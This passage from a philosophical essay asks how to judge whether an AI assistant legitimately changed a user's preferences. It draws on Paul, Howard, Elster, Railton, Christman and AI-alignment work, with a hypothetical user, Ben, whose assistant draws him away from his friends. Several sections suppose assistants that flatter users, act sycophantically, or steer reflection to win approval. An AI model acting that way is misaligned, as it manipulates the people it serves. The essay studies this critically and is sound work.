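L. A. Paul gives the most influential account of such choices. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks you to imagine that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They love it, would never go back, and tell you that a mere human can't understand what it is like.

A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Tasting durian for the first time only teaches someone what it tastes like. Having a first child, Paul's main example, often does both.

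The vampires' testimony is sincere and unanimous, but it comes from people with vampires' preferences. Paul (2019) explains in *Reply to Symposiasts* that if the experience itself makes you happy to have had it, you have no independent way to evaluate whether it was right for you. She adds that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem content afterwards, which is no reason to have one. A lobotomy, like Harman's drug, damages the person's ability to judge. The vampires are a harder case because their faculties are, if anything, sharper than before.

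Critics have mostly attacked the claim that people can't know what such experiences will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Harman thinks that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that it seems rational to look into, because everyone enjoys doing so, though nobody can describe it. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

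These replies make ignorance look manageable, but they don't solve the problem of changed preferences. Ben could have predicted exactly how content he would be and still not have known whether to count that contentment in favour of the change. Villiger notes that a person facing such a choice has to decide whether to base it on past, present or transformed preferences.

Paul suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover who you will become. Villiger reports that few have accepted this, partly because it doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. Ben would have found it hard to follow because he never faced one decisive choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about love. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but after some decades together the person has changed in ways they couldn't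 have imagined. Ben asked about a recipe and then about a quarrel at work, and neither seemed to require a decision about what kind of person to be.

Richard Pettigrew proposes giving every self some influence over the decision. In its simplest form, his method adds up how much each of them values an outcome:

$$V(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the value that the self at time $i$ places on outcome $o$, and $w_i$ is the weight that self receives. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people and assumes we can compare the selves' valuations on a common scale. The method would also favour whichever influence produces the most enthusiasm, as in Mary's case. If Ben would be equally pleased with either life for the next forty years, his later selves' valuations cancel out, and the earlier self, who preferred his friends, determines the result. But if the assistant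 made him slightly more enthusiastic in each of those years, the later selves could easily outweigh the earlier one.

The weights are also open to dispute. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune asks his wife to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. He would presumably give his richer, more conservative self a weight of zero. Briggs suggests counting the preferences a person actually has over time, without favouring the present ones, and ignoring those they only might have had. But if an assistant changes Ben's preferences, this method counts the ones the assistant produced and ignores the ones it prevented.

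### Changing someone else

In *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast with Paul, the hosts ask whether social media designers should serve the preferences people have now or the ones they will have after becoming users. Unlike a would-be vampire, the designers are making a decision that will change somebody else.

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines this kind of decision through parents, who often tell a child "you'll be glad I did it". A parent who says this about piano lessons is claiming that making the child take them is a permissible way to treat him, not that they are the best possible use of her money. Howard also distinguishes endorsing a decision from accepting its result. If a father gambles his son's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the son may be happy to have the money without thinking the gamble was justified.

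Even full endorsement afterwards doesn't show that a change was good. Howard retells a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns. As an old man, the clown explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said gratefully that his own father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of such things. The father might well have predicted this gratitude, but it doesn't justify breaking his son's legs.

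John Rawls gave a similar example, in which a psychiatrist uses shock treatment to make a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. Rawls thought the patient's later approval would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard explains that justifying the treatment by that approval would be circular, because the psychiatrist would be giving the treatment on the grounds that the patient will be glad of it, when she will be glad because he gave it. An AI system rewarded only for the user's final approval would have a similar incentive to produce that approval along with the change.

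Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls draws his conclusion too quickly, because every value a person holds has some cause. A girl might hate practising scales at eight and love playing the piano at twenty. The lessons caused her to love it, but she can now explain what is good about music without mentioning them. She also knows what it is like to play well, which she didn't know at eight. If her approval counted for nothing because the lessons produced it, we would also have to dismiss people's approval of most of what schools do, and parents' reports that having children was worthwhile. Gerald Dworkin called paternalism by parents a wager on what their children will later recognise as wise.

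Howard sees further advantages in consulting a child's future attitudes. It makes parents consider what their own child will care about, which is useful when people disagree about what a good life is. It also lets parents make decisions about experiences they can't imagine. For example, hearing parents can ask deaf adults how they feel about their lives without knowing what it is like to be deaf.

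This is a good defence of Ana's approval. She can say what she finds interesting about sampling bias, and her earlier self had never seriously tried statistics. It is less convincing for Ben, even if his later self is well informed. Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide. Children have to get their values from somewhere, and we generally accept that their parents may influence them. But Ben was an adult with a settled preference for his friends, and he never asked anyone to revise it.

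His later self still knows things that his earlier self didn't, such as how the evenings feel and whether he sleeps better after them. It is sensible to defer to him on these questions, for the reasons that support the principle about beliefs. But his ranking of those evenings above his friends may reflect a changed standard as well as better information. A researcher could reasonably trust his description of his life more than his judgment of it, although attachment can bias descriptions too.

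### Sour grapes

Adaptive preferences are one way a later verdict can become unreliable. On Jon Elster's account, as Howard explains it, an adaptive preference forms subconsciously when someone's options shrink, so that they come to prefer what is still available to what they can no longer have. The fox in the fable, for example, can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Some philosophers define adaptive preferences by the oppressive circumstances in which they form, and others require the preferred option to be bad. Elster's definition depends only on how the preference formed, so we can apply it without first agreeing on which options are good.

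That makes it useful against the clown's father, who believes that clowning is the best profession. Even he must admit that breaking his son's legs would rule out many other lives, so he can't tell whether his son's future contentment would be a real appreciation of clowning or a way of coping with having little else. The son might not be able to tell either, because on Elster's account the adjustment is subconscious.

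Howard doesn't think Stevie's mother has to make the same admission, because she can reasonably believe that deafness makes some goals harder to reach but not impossible, and that many of the obstacles come from how other people treat deaf people. Howard admits that this oversimplifies what disability advocates believe. The distinction between a harder goal and an impossible one is also less sharp than the argument needs, since a goal can become so hard that almost nobody reaches it.

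Whether Elster's account explains Ben's change depends largely on the order of events. If he started to prefer the assistant while his friends were still ringing every Friday, it doesn't. If he decided that his friends had never been much fun only after he had repeatedly turned them down and they had given up on him, it may explain the change very well. His message history and what he does when somebody invites him out would help to settle this. Ana's options seem to have grown, so there is less reason to suspect adaptation in her case.

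But troubling influence can produce a preference that isn't adaptive in this sense. If an assistant flattered Ben until other company seemed dull, it would have changed the relative appeal of his options without removing any of them.

### Comparing the possible futures

Howard proposes that the decision-maker predict the other person's attitude under each available course of action, not just one, and ask whether that attitude would be reasonable. A choice has good support if the other person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Howard's test avoids the problem with Mary because it doesn't compare how strongly the person would feel in each case.

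The table applies this method to the cases so far. The last two rows extend it to Ana and Ben, on the assumption that Ben's friends had already drifted away when his preference changed.

| Decision | Attitude if it goes ahead | Attitude if it doesn't | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Reasonably glad | Reasonable regret | Working on it |
| Breaking the clown's legs | Glad, but perhaps through adaptation | Reasonably glad | Leaving his legs alone |
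| Leaving Stevie without an implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | Neither option |
| Encouraging Ana's interest in statistics | Reasonably glad | Probably content | Neither option |
| Encouraging Ben's preference for the assistant | Glad, but perhaps through adaptation | Probably glad to have kept his friends | Not encouraging it |

When the comparison supports neither option, Howard doesn't conclude that both are equally good. Stevie's parents have to go on deliberating on other grounds.

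The method treats Ana and Ben differently without assuming that statistics is better than a machine's company, which asking them directly could not do. But its result for Ana is disappointing. She wouldn't regret missing out on statistics because she wouldn't know what she had missed, and the same is true of many adults who never had piano lessons. Requiring regret therefore makes it hard to justify introducing a person to something new, even when it would enrich their life. Harman considers almost the same requirement but has a different doubt about it. Just as attachment can make people reasonably glad of a worse outcome, some kind of aversion might make them reasonably regret a better one. She leaves open whether such aversions exist.

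The test also has a practical problem, because nobody can interview the Ben who kept his friends. A developer could partly address this by randomly assigning some users an assistant that encourages them to see their friends and others an assistant that doesn't, then asking both groups a year later whether they were glad of how the year had gone. If 90% of each group said yes, their approval would give the developer no reason to prefer either design. An ordinary satisfaction survey would cover only one group, and its 90% would look like strong support for that group's assistant.

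### One preference judged at two times

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another. Suppose Ben's friends are gone and he has built a contented life around the assistant. Given what he now cares about, his quiet evenings may be better for him than trying to revive the old ones. But it can also be true that developing differently a year ago, perhaps by learning to handle quarrels, would have been better for him.

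Harman draws a similar distinction when she discusses deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured them as babies. Some of them argue that because their preference is reasonable, everyone should have had it when they were babies, so nobody should cure deaf babies now. Harman accepts that the preference is reasonable now, but not that it was already reasonable before a life of deafness had shaped them. On her view, we can value these adults as they are and still choose differently for a child. This point about timing doesn't depend on her belief that hearing is better.

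A developer with many contented users like Ben has to make the same distinction. The users' approval is a good reason not to withdraw the assistant overnight for their own good, but a much weaker reason to change next year's users, who still prefer their friends, in the same way.

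## Asking an idealised version of the user

Ben already has the preference he is judging, and he knows little about how the assistant influenced him. To address these problems, we could ask whether he would approve if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and were free of the assistant's influence. This works only if we can describe the idealised Ben precisely enough to work out his answer.

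### Full-information accounts

Philosophers devised this kind of judge to explain what makes something good for a person. Actual desires are an unreliable guide to this. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. He also imagines that he would love pineapple but doesn't want to eat it because he has never tasted it. Full-information accounts therefore use informed desires instead. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who trusted the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options.

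Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). To test Ben's wish to spend Friday evening with the assistant, we would first collect the relevant evidence, including what other people say about their own experience. Ben would then picture this evidence repeatedly, as vividly as possible, at moments when it could affect what he wants, such as when he is about to open the app. Nobody could reward him for the right answer, use their prestige to sway him or call his evenings "wasted". Brandt would call the wish rational if it survived this process and irrational if it disappeared.

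A desire can survive reflection because it is well founded or because it is too deeply ingrained to shift. Brandt accepted that both kinds count as rational, so a craving that no amount of information could weaken would pass. His rules also exclude other people's influence during the reflection, but not their earlier influence on Ben. The procedure starts from Ben's current desires, which a year of conversation with the assistant helped to form.

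Peter Railton's 1986 version separates the judge from the person being advised. In *Moral Realism*, he describes Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has Lonnie's psychology but knows Lonnie's body and circumstances completely and vividly, and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

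We can construct Ben-Plus in the same way. He knows how the developer trained the assistant, what Ben's friends say about him and how each way of spending the next five years would turn out. He might want Ben to want two evenings a week with his friends, or he might conclude that they were never good company. But this construction also starts from Ben's present psychology. To remove the assistant's influence, we would have to start from the Ben of a year ago, or from the person he would have become without the assistant. The Ben of a year ago hadn't yet learned to put his feelings into words, and we might not want to discard that along with the attachment. (Theories of autonomy with historical conditions try to say which influences should be removed.)

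### What the judge would have to know

The repair assumes that Ben-Plus can know what both lives are like. J. David Velleman questioned part of this in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988), pointing out that people can represent the same facts in different ways and may react differently to each. A chart of Ben's unanswered messages and a friend's story about waiting for him in the pub could contain much the same information, but only the story might move him. Requiring the facts to be vivid doesn't tell us which presentation to use.

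Descriptions may also leave out what matters most. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, largely because a judge would need to experience some lives firsthand to compare them. If the judge lived each life in turn, she would already have known several by the time she came to the life of an Amish woman who had never known any alternative, so she could not experience it as that woman does. If we instead erased her memory before each life and restored all the memories at the end, she would suddenly remember many lives, each with its own view of what matters, and would need some way to decide between them.

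*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a related problem about choosing between lives that would make us different people, such as a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, since trying a flavour doesn't normally change a person's tastes. Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

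This only partly applies to Ben. He has lived both ways within about a year, and he probably remembers what a good evening with his friends was like. But he now remembers those evenings as someone who finds quarrels tiring and has got used to a listener who never interrupts. Ben-Plus would have to feel both the earlier Ben's desire to go to the pub and the later Ben's relief at staying in. That seems possible for a single evening, but much harder for the decades of friendship or solitude that might follow.

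Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such a judge to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require the judge to know everything about the options. An account could instead be based on what Ben would want if he knew everything he is capable of knowing. This judge is more recognisably Ben, and we have a better chance of predicting his answer. But he may not know the thing that would have changed his mind, such as what it is like to be seventy and have no old friends.

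### Whether the adviser speaks for Ben

Even if Ben-Plus is possible, he may be too different from Ben to speak for him. Sobel worried that an idealised self who had known far richer lives might regard an ordinary life as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and might not want to go on living it. Railton's wording is meant to help by having Ben-Plus advise Ben rather than choose a life for himself. Ben-Plus may have no interest in the pub or the assistant but can still judge whether they suit Ben, just as a mathematician who has no use for a beginner's textbook can still see that it is the right one for a beginner.

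Rosati doubts that this is enough. She holds that a person's good must connect with something the person cares about, and that an adviser can break that connection. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If she has none herself, his empathetic wishes may leave her unmoved, much as a chocolate-hater has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. Ben could likewise reply that he sees Ben-Plus misses them but doesn't miss them himself.

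Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to another of Rosati's objections, that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motives, when the person may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu proposes counting the ideals among the motives. If Ben still thinks of himself as a loyal friend, Ben-Plus has that ideal too and can advise him to act on it, even though Ben no longer feels like going out. The reply depends on Ben still holding the ideal. If the assistant has persuaded him that loyalty is overrated, Ben-Plus may share that opinion.

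Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self can't reasonably want Ben to want something that it would be irrational for Ben to want, and that whether a desire is rational depends on how Ben could come to have it. The adviser can therefore recommend only what he could reliably convey to Ben and justify to him. Telling Ben "Two of your friends have asked your sister whether you are ill" might give him a good enough reason to ring them, but "You would understand if you were me" would not.

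This restriction makes the idealised judge much more useful for assessing AI systems, because without it a developer could defend almost any change by appealing to a wiser Ben whose reasons nobody can check. But the restriction also rules out some good advice. Nobody could have conveyed to Ana in her first week what she would later find beautiful about a well-designed sample. An adviser could only have told her that people often come to enjoy the subject, and hoped that she would try it.

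### Choosing how to idealise

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies replacing actual desires with idealised ones. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check that my watch has a fresh battery, because the time doesn't depend on my watch. But if the time were whatever my watch showed, changing the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Enoch thinks idealised desires face the same difficulty. Better information may help Ben-Plus, his idealised self, find out what is good for Ben if there is an independent fact about it, but if Ben's good is whatever Ben-Plus wants, it is unclear why Ben-Plus's desires should count for more than Ben's.

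Sobel answered in 2009 that information shows the judge what an option would really be like, and that a desire for an option should be a response to the option itself. He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates so that nobody is still tasting toothpaste. They can do this without a theory about which flavour is best, because they only want to find out which one each person likes when they taste it properly.

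This is a good reason to correct Ben's factual mistakes, but it doesn't follow that we can also remove everything the year changed in him. Cleansing the palate works because the toothpaste wears off and the taster's underlying tastes stay the same. For Ben, we first have to decide whether his impatience with quarrels is a temporary distortion, like the toothpaste, or one of his underlying preferences. An organiser who thought the old friendships were better would be tempted to call it a distortion, while a company that sells the assistant would be tempted to say it is what Ben really prefers.

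Equally reasonable ways of idealising Ben could lead to different verdicts. Suppose one Ben spends a month hearing from his friends and then reads his conversations with the assistant, while another does the reverse. Both end up with the same information, but the first may read the conversations as an account of his withdrawal, and the second may hear his friends' complaints as more of the pressure he was glad to escape. We could also have him judge calmly, which might favour the quiet evenings, or with strong sympathy for everyone involved, which might favour his friends. More information can't settle which procedure to use, because the two Bens disagree about what the information should mean to them.

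Perhaps Ben's own standards of good reflection should determine the procedure. This respects him, but he may have no settled standards, or two that conflict. He might also think that important decisions call for a long talk with someone who knows him well, and now believe that the assistant knows him best. Letting him choose the procedure would then reintroduce the assistant's influence. Watson's objection would also apply again, because Ben's opinions about reflection would have an authority that his other opinions lack, and they could be wrong too.

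We can't appeal instead to the standards an idealised Ben would choose unless we already have a procedure for idealising him. Requiring the idealised Ben to approve of that procedure doesn't help, because effective brainwashing could also meet this requirement. People who come out of it believing they have seen the truth will naturally approve of how they came to see it.

The problem is less serious if the different procedures mostly give the same results. Versions of Ben-Plus who disagree about how Ben should spend his Fridays could still agree that he shouldn't believe a false story about his friends, or that the assistant shouldn't have hidden an invitation from him. A developer could treat a change as suspect when almost every plausible version rejects it, and admit that the method gives no answer when they are divided. Used this way, idealisation can catch clear mistakes, but it can't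 show that every change it leaves standing is good. The versions may well be divided about Ben's contentment.

### When the later preference is no better informed

Researchers in AI alignment have proposed a similar repair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe methods that treat preference change as learning. In one, a person gradually discovers their stable underlying preferences, and the AI system tries to satisfy those. In another, the system corrects for the person's false beliefs and aims at what they would prefer if better informed. The same approach could extend to reflection if the system modelled how people reason with limited time and attention, then inferred what they would want if they thought harder.

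Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider asking an idealised version of the user only a partial solution. Preferences can also change through drift, a deliberate decision to value something new, a transformative experience, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases, they argue, the later preference needn't be better informed or more rational than the earlier one. Giving each version of the person all the facts doesn't settle which one an AI system should serve.

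If Ben stays in only because he wrongly believes that his friends are tired of him, the informed judge corrects a mistake and his underlying preferences haven't changed. But suppose he learns that his friends miss him, what the training rewarded and what tends to happen to people who see less of others. He is touched, but still prefers to stay in. His earlier self, given the same facts, would have gone out. More information can't settle this disagreement, because the two selves care about different things.

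So asking an idealised version of the user works best in cases that only look like preference change, and it tends to fail when what a person wants for its own sake has changed. That is a serious limitation for a test of preference change, although correcting mistakes is still valuable.

An assistant that simply served Ben's current preferences would have a reason to steer them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn. Adding up the preferences of his earlier and later selves would revive the dispute over Pettigrew's weights and treat him as a series of separate moments rather than one person with a single life to lead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with standards for how a good assistant ought to behave, which the people affected could agree on. Ben's informed approval would then be one consideration among several, and someone would still have to decide what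 a good assistant should do for Ben on a Friday evening.

### How late the judgment should come

The test must also specify when the idealised user makes the judgement. A year after Ben first asks about a recipe, he may have information that wasn't available before, and he will know still more at seventy. Economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, have debated how much of this later knowledge should count.

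Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, propose that algorithms should help people make the choices they would make on their most considered judgment. They call this reflective equilibrium, borrowing the term from John Rawls. Their model compares a person's actual choice $D(X)$ with the choice $D^*(X)$ they would make after careful thought, with all the information they could feasibly have at the time:

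$$\varepsilon(X)=D(X)-D^*(X)$$

The person's error, $\varepsilon(X)$, is the difference between what they choose and $D^*$, what they would choose after careful thought. $X$ stands for their circumstances and preferences. If Ben spends five evenings a week with the assistant but would choose three after careful thought, his error is two evenings. Because $D^*$ differs from person to person, an algorithm shouldn't push everyone in the same direction, as an ordinary nudge does.

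The standard applies to the moment of choice. Ludwig and colleagues say that later events don't make a decision a mistake, and neither does a later change in the person's preferences. This is fair to the person choosing, who can't be expected to foresee everything. It is less helpful when the choice itself changes the preferences. Ben's preferences are part of $X$, so an assistant could reduce his error in two ways. It could help him cut down to three evenings, or it could change him until five is what he would choose after careful thought. The formula gives the same score, zero, in both cases.

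Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, supports the general approach but objects to its limited time horizon. A choice can survive reflection now and still look wrong months or decades later, and he thinks Ludwig and colleagues exclude this possibility by definition. He imagines a seventy-year-old who realises that a choice he once endorsed on reflection did not survive "time and experience". Nagaraj asks whether we should measure welfare by the immediate endorsement or the later reappraisal, and calls for a principled way to balance respect for considered preferences against intervention when errors are predictable. His example of a good choice is the Maruti 800 he helped his father buy, which the family would have chosen again after living with it.

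Ludwig and colleagues themselves use hindsight as evidence that people save too little, citing a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. This regret could reveal a mistake that careful thought would have exposed at the time, or it could reflect the priorities of people who now need the money and no longer need what they spent it on. The survey alone can't separate these explanations, and neither could a survey of elderly users who regretted their years with an assistant.

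If we waited until Ben was seventy, he would know whether the assistant was any comfort when he was ill and whether he missed having people who remembered him at thirty. But he would also have had forty more years to adapt to the life he was judging, so his description of it would still deserve more trust than his verdict. A developer deciding what to train next month can't wait that long and in practice can only predict his verdict.

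### When the assistant guides the reflection

An AI system is the obvious candidate to make the prediction or to help Ben reflect. Ludwig and colleagues welcome this. They define reflective equilibrium by the choice a person reaches, not by how they reach it, so algorithms could do much of the reflecting. They see how much the person should do as a design choice that trades off saving effort against preserving agency.

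That may be acceptable for comparing credit cards, where the terms are written down and someone can check the system's summary against them. In Ben's case there is no such document. An assistant that predicts what he would think on reflection has to rely largely on what he has told it, most of which he said while the assistant was influencing him. If it predicts that he would approve and tells him so, he may come to approve partly because of the prediction, which would then look accurate.

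Guided reflection has a similar problem. Nagaraj notes that AI systems can be sycophantic, amplifying what users already say they want, or so authoritative that they crowd out the user's own thinking. He adds that design choices can tilt reflection towards whatever the system treats as salient. An assistant could ask Ben, "What do you value about our evenings?" or "Who have you stopped seeing this year?" Both questions are fair and neither contains a falsehood, but a month of the first would probably leave Ben with different preferences than a month of the second.

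Nagaraj's own small simulation shows how easily this happens. He had two AI agents choose between a practical car and a luxury one, and built one agent to be swayed towards the luxury car against its own considered preference. General advice in favour of practicality did not correct the biased agent, but asking it to reflect on its own values and choose again did. However, he asked the agents to reflect only if they had picked the luxury car. He could justify this because he had built in the bias and knew which choice was the mistake. If a developer asked Ben to think again only when he chose the assistant, or only when he chose his friends, the request would nudge him towards the other option.

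Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a choice is stable by showing a small random sample of users new framings and persuasive arguments. Researchers would treat those who didn't change their minds as probably having reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues call the method imperfect, and it is particularly weak for preferences that an assistant has helped to form. A firm attachment could keep Ben from changing his mind, while Ana, who is thoughtful and open to argument, might waver about her career whenever someone raised a good point. Nagaraj adds that the method assumes a short time horizon.

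Some precautions would make the exercise more trustworthy. Nagaraj suggests contradictory prompts, explanations of why the system's own advice might be wrong, and displays of uncertainty, and he wants people to keep making their own decisions. For Ben, this could mean hearing the case for and against his present life from something other than the assistant he is attached to, and answering the same questions whichever way he leans. He could also spend a few weeks without the assistant and talk to the friends themselves. Somebody would still have to choose the questions and decide when he had reflected enough, and a company that earns money from the evenings he spends with the assistant has an interest in both decisions.

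## Autonomy-based tests of how a change came about

An autonomy-based test depends on whether the actual Ben governed the process that changed him. It doesn't require a hypothetical wiser Ben, and it doesn't start from the actual Ben's opinion of the result. Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence was an early step in this direction, but it left open which kinds of influence subvert a person's judgment. Later philosophers have tried to settle this, some by describing histories that disqualify a preference and others by describing the control a person needs during the change.

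The approach has a practical advantage because somebody could read the record of Ben's year, whereas nobody can interview Ben-Plus. That record includes his conversations, the invitations he turned down and the developer's notes on what it rewarded.

### Two women with the same values

The best-known reason for looking at a preference's history is a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele, retold in *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025). Ann is a workaholic who, we can suppose, became one unaided. Beth has more balanced preferences and hopes until manipulators replace them overnight with Ann's. The next morning, both women want to spend the weekend working. Both are glad to be like that and, if asked, say they approve of being glad.

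A test based only on present endorsement has to treat Ann and Beth alike, because their present attitudes are the same. Adding higher levels of approval doesn't help, since the manipulators can copy those too. Giving Beth more information doesn't help either if she would judge it by Ann's standards. The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it depends only on how a person's mind is arranged when they act, and he notes the popular objection that a manipulated person's mind can have the right arrangement. Mogensen observes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of authors hold, for this kind of reason, that a person's current state of mind doesn't settle whether they are autonomous.

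Frankfurt thought the causes of a desire were irrelevant to responsibility, and he accepted this result. In a 2002 passage that Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt added only that a wholehearted desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. This condition doesn't exclude Beth, whose new values fit together as well as Ann's do.

Mele replies with a principle about responsibility. A person doesn't act freely, and isn't morally responsible for an action, if four things are true together:

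1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he didn't consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values so that the action attracted him.
4. Because of the transformation, either he can't bring himself to do otherwise, or the only values that would help him do otherwise are also new ones.

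For example, a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer.

The principle requires only the absence of a bad history. Mele doesn't require a good one because of an imaginary woman called Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a person is possible, he thinks she could be responsible for her first action, although she has no history. For AI systems, a negative condition like this would be met if nothing disqualifying had happened to Ana, and nobody would have to prove that she earned her love of statistics.

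But the principle doesn't apply to Ben either. His old values never ruled out a quiet evening with a machine, and the change took a year of conversations in which he took part. Metz points out that real indoctrination is also slow, messy and resistible, unlike the overnight operations philosophers tend to imagine. A principle designed for those operations may miss most of the influence an AI system is likely to have. We can't easily adapt it to milder influence, because few people have explored how total manipulation relates to ordinary manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*.

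Responsibility also differs from legitimacy. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) considers another Beth, whom covert manipulation has turned into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. He argues that if she maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because the act expresses real ill will, whatever its source. Even if he is right, the people who manipulated her have still wronged her. Similarly, a friend could be annoyed with Ben for missing her birthday and also think the developer did something wrong.

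### Whether the person would disown the preference

John Christman's historical account of autonomy depends on how a person would react to the way a desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes the 1991 version in *History and Personal Autonomy*. On that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended. The lack of resistance mustn't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. To apply this to Ben, we would imagine him watching his year unfold, from the first declined invitation to the conversations at two in the morning, and ask whether he would have tried to stop what was happening.

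In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead how the person would regard the result after learning its history. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the five conditions, which concern a person's basic values and commitments:

1. The person is able to form effective intentions to act on the value.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
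3. We suppose that she reflects on it at length, under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how it arose.
4. She would not then be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. Nothing that distorts reflection constrains this imagined reflection.

Alienation from a value is stronger than mixed feelings about it. Christman describes it as feeling constrained by a trait and decidedly wanting to repudiate it. He prefers this to Frankfurt's identification because "identifying" with a trait can mean either acknowledging it or approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak a test, since an addict can acknowledge a craving that rules his life. But approval is too strict, because a man's stubbornness may be entirely his own even if he wishes he were less stubborn.

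To take the test, Ben would need to know what the assistant's training rewarded and when he stopped answering his friends. His new preference would fail if he felt used and wanted to be rid of it, and would probably pass if he shrugged and said that the company's motives were its own business.

The result is less clear for the workaholic Beth. She might be horrified to learn on Monday that somebody rewrote her values on Sunday night. But she now thinks as Ann does, and Ann might think getting more done is worth losing a few hobbies. Beth could learn the whole story, feel no alienation and go back to work. To disqualify her new values, we would have to use the fifth condition and argue that the values distort her reflection on them. That may be true, but the result then depends on what counts as distortion, which is much the same question that Dworkin left open.

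Quante finds a further ambiguity in the fourth condition. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes little more than people whose sense of themselves has broken down. If milder alienation counts too, the test becomes about as demanding as the requirement of approval that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante also notes that Frankfurt and Christman both rely on people's actual or imagined evaluations of themselves. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, likewise includes not being alienated from a desire among the forms of endorsement that theories of autonomy commonly use. Christman's test is therefore a less demanding version of process endorsement, with a partly idealised judge.

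The judge's reflection can also be entirely hypothetical. A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that someone who has never asked how to live could then count as fully autonomous, as long as reflection wouldn't have troubled her. The reviewer thinks autonomy takes at least some actual reflection. He adds that a hypothetical test lets outsiders decide the matter for her, although Christman wants people to speak for themselves. But Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that requiring a great deal of actual reflection seems to presuppose more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

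Ben's attachment raises a problem that more knowledge wouldn't solve. *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) argues that none of the main accounts of autonomy explains what is wrong with one subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination, and that we need a condition about emotions, including whom a person depends on emotionally. If the thought of losing the assistant frightens Ben, he could read an accurate history of his year and still be unable to face disowning the preference that year produced.

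Quante proposes treating people as autonomous by default and withdrawing that presumption only when somebody raises a specific challenge. Most of us treat our friends' new interests this way, and Ana would not have to justify hers. The approach works less well when the people who might raise a challenge lack the relevant facts. Ben's friends can see that he has stopped going out with them, but only the developer knows what it trained the assistant to do.

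### Three routes to loving jazz

Nora Ammann also treats legitimacy as a property of the process. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions operate. For example, a parliament can pass a foolish law by a proper procedure. She avoids judging the new value itself because the change also alters the standards for judging it.

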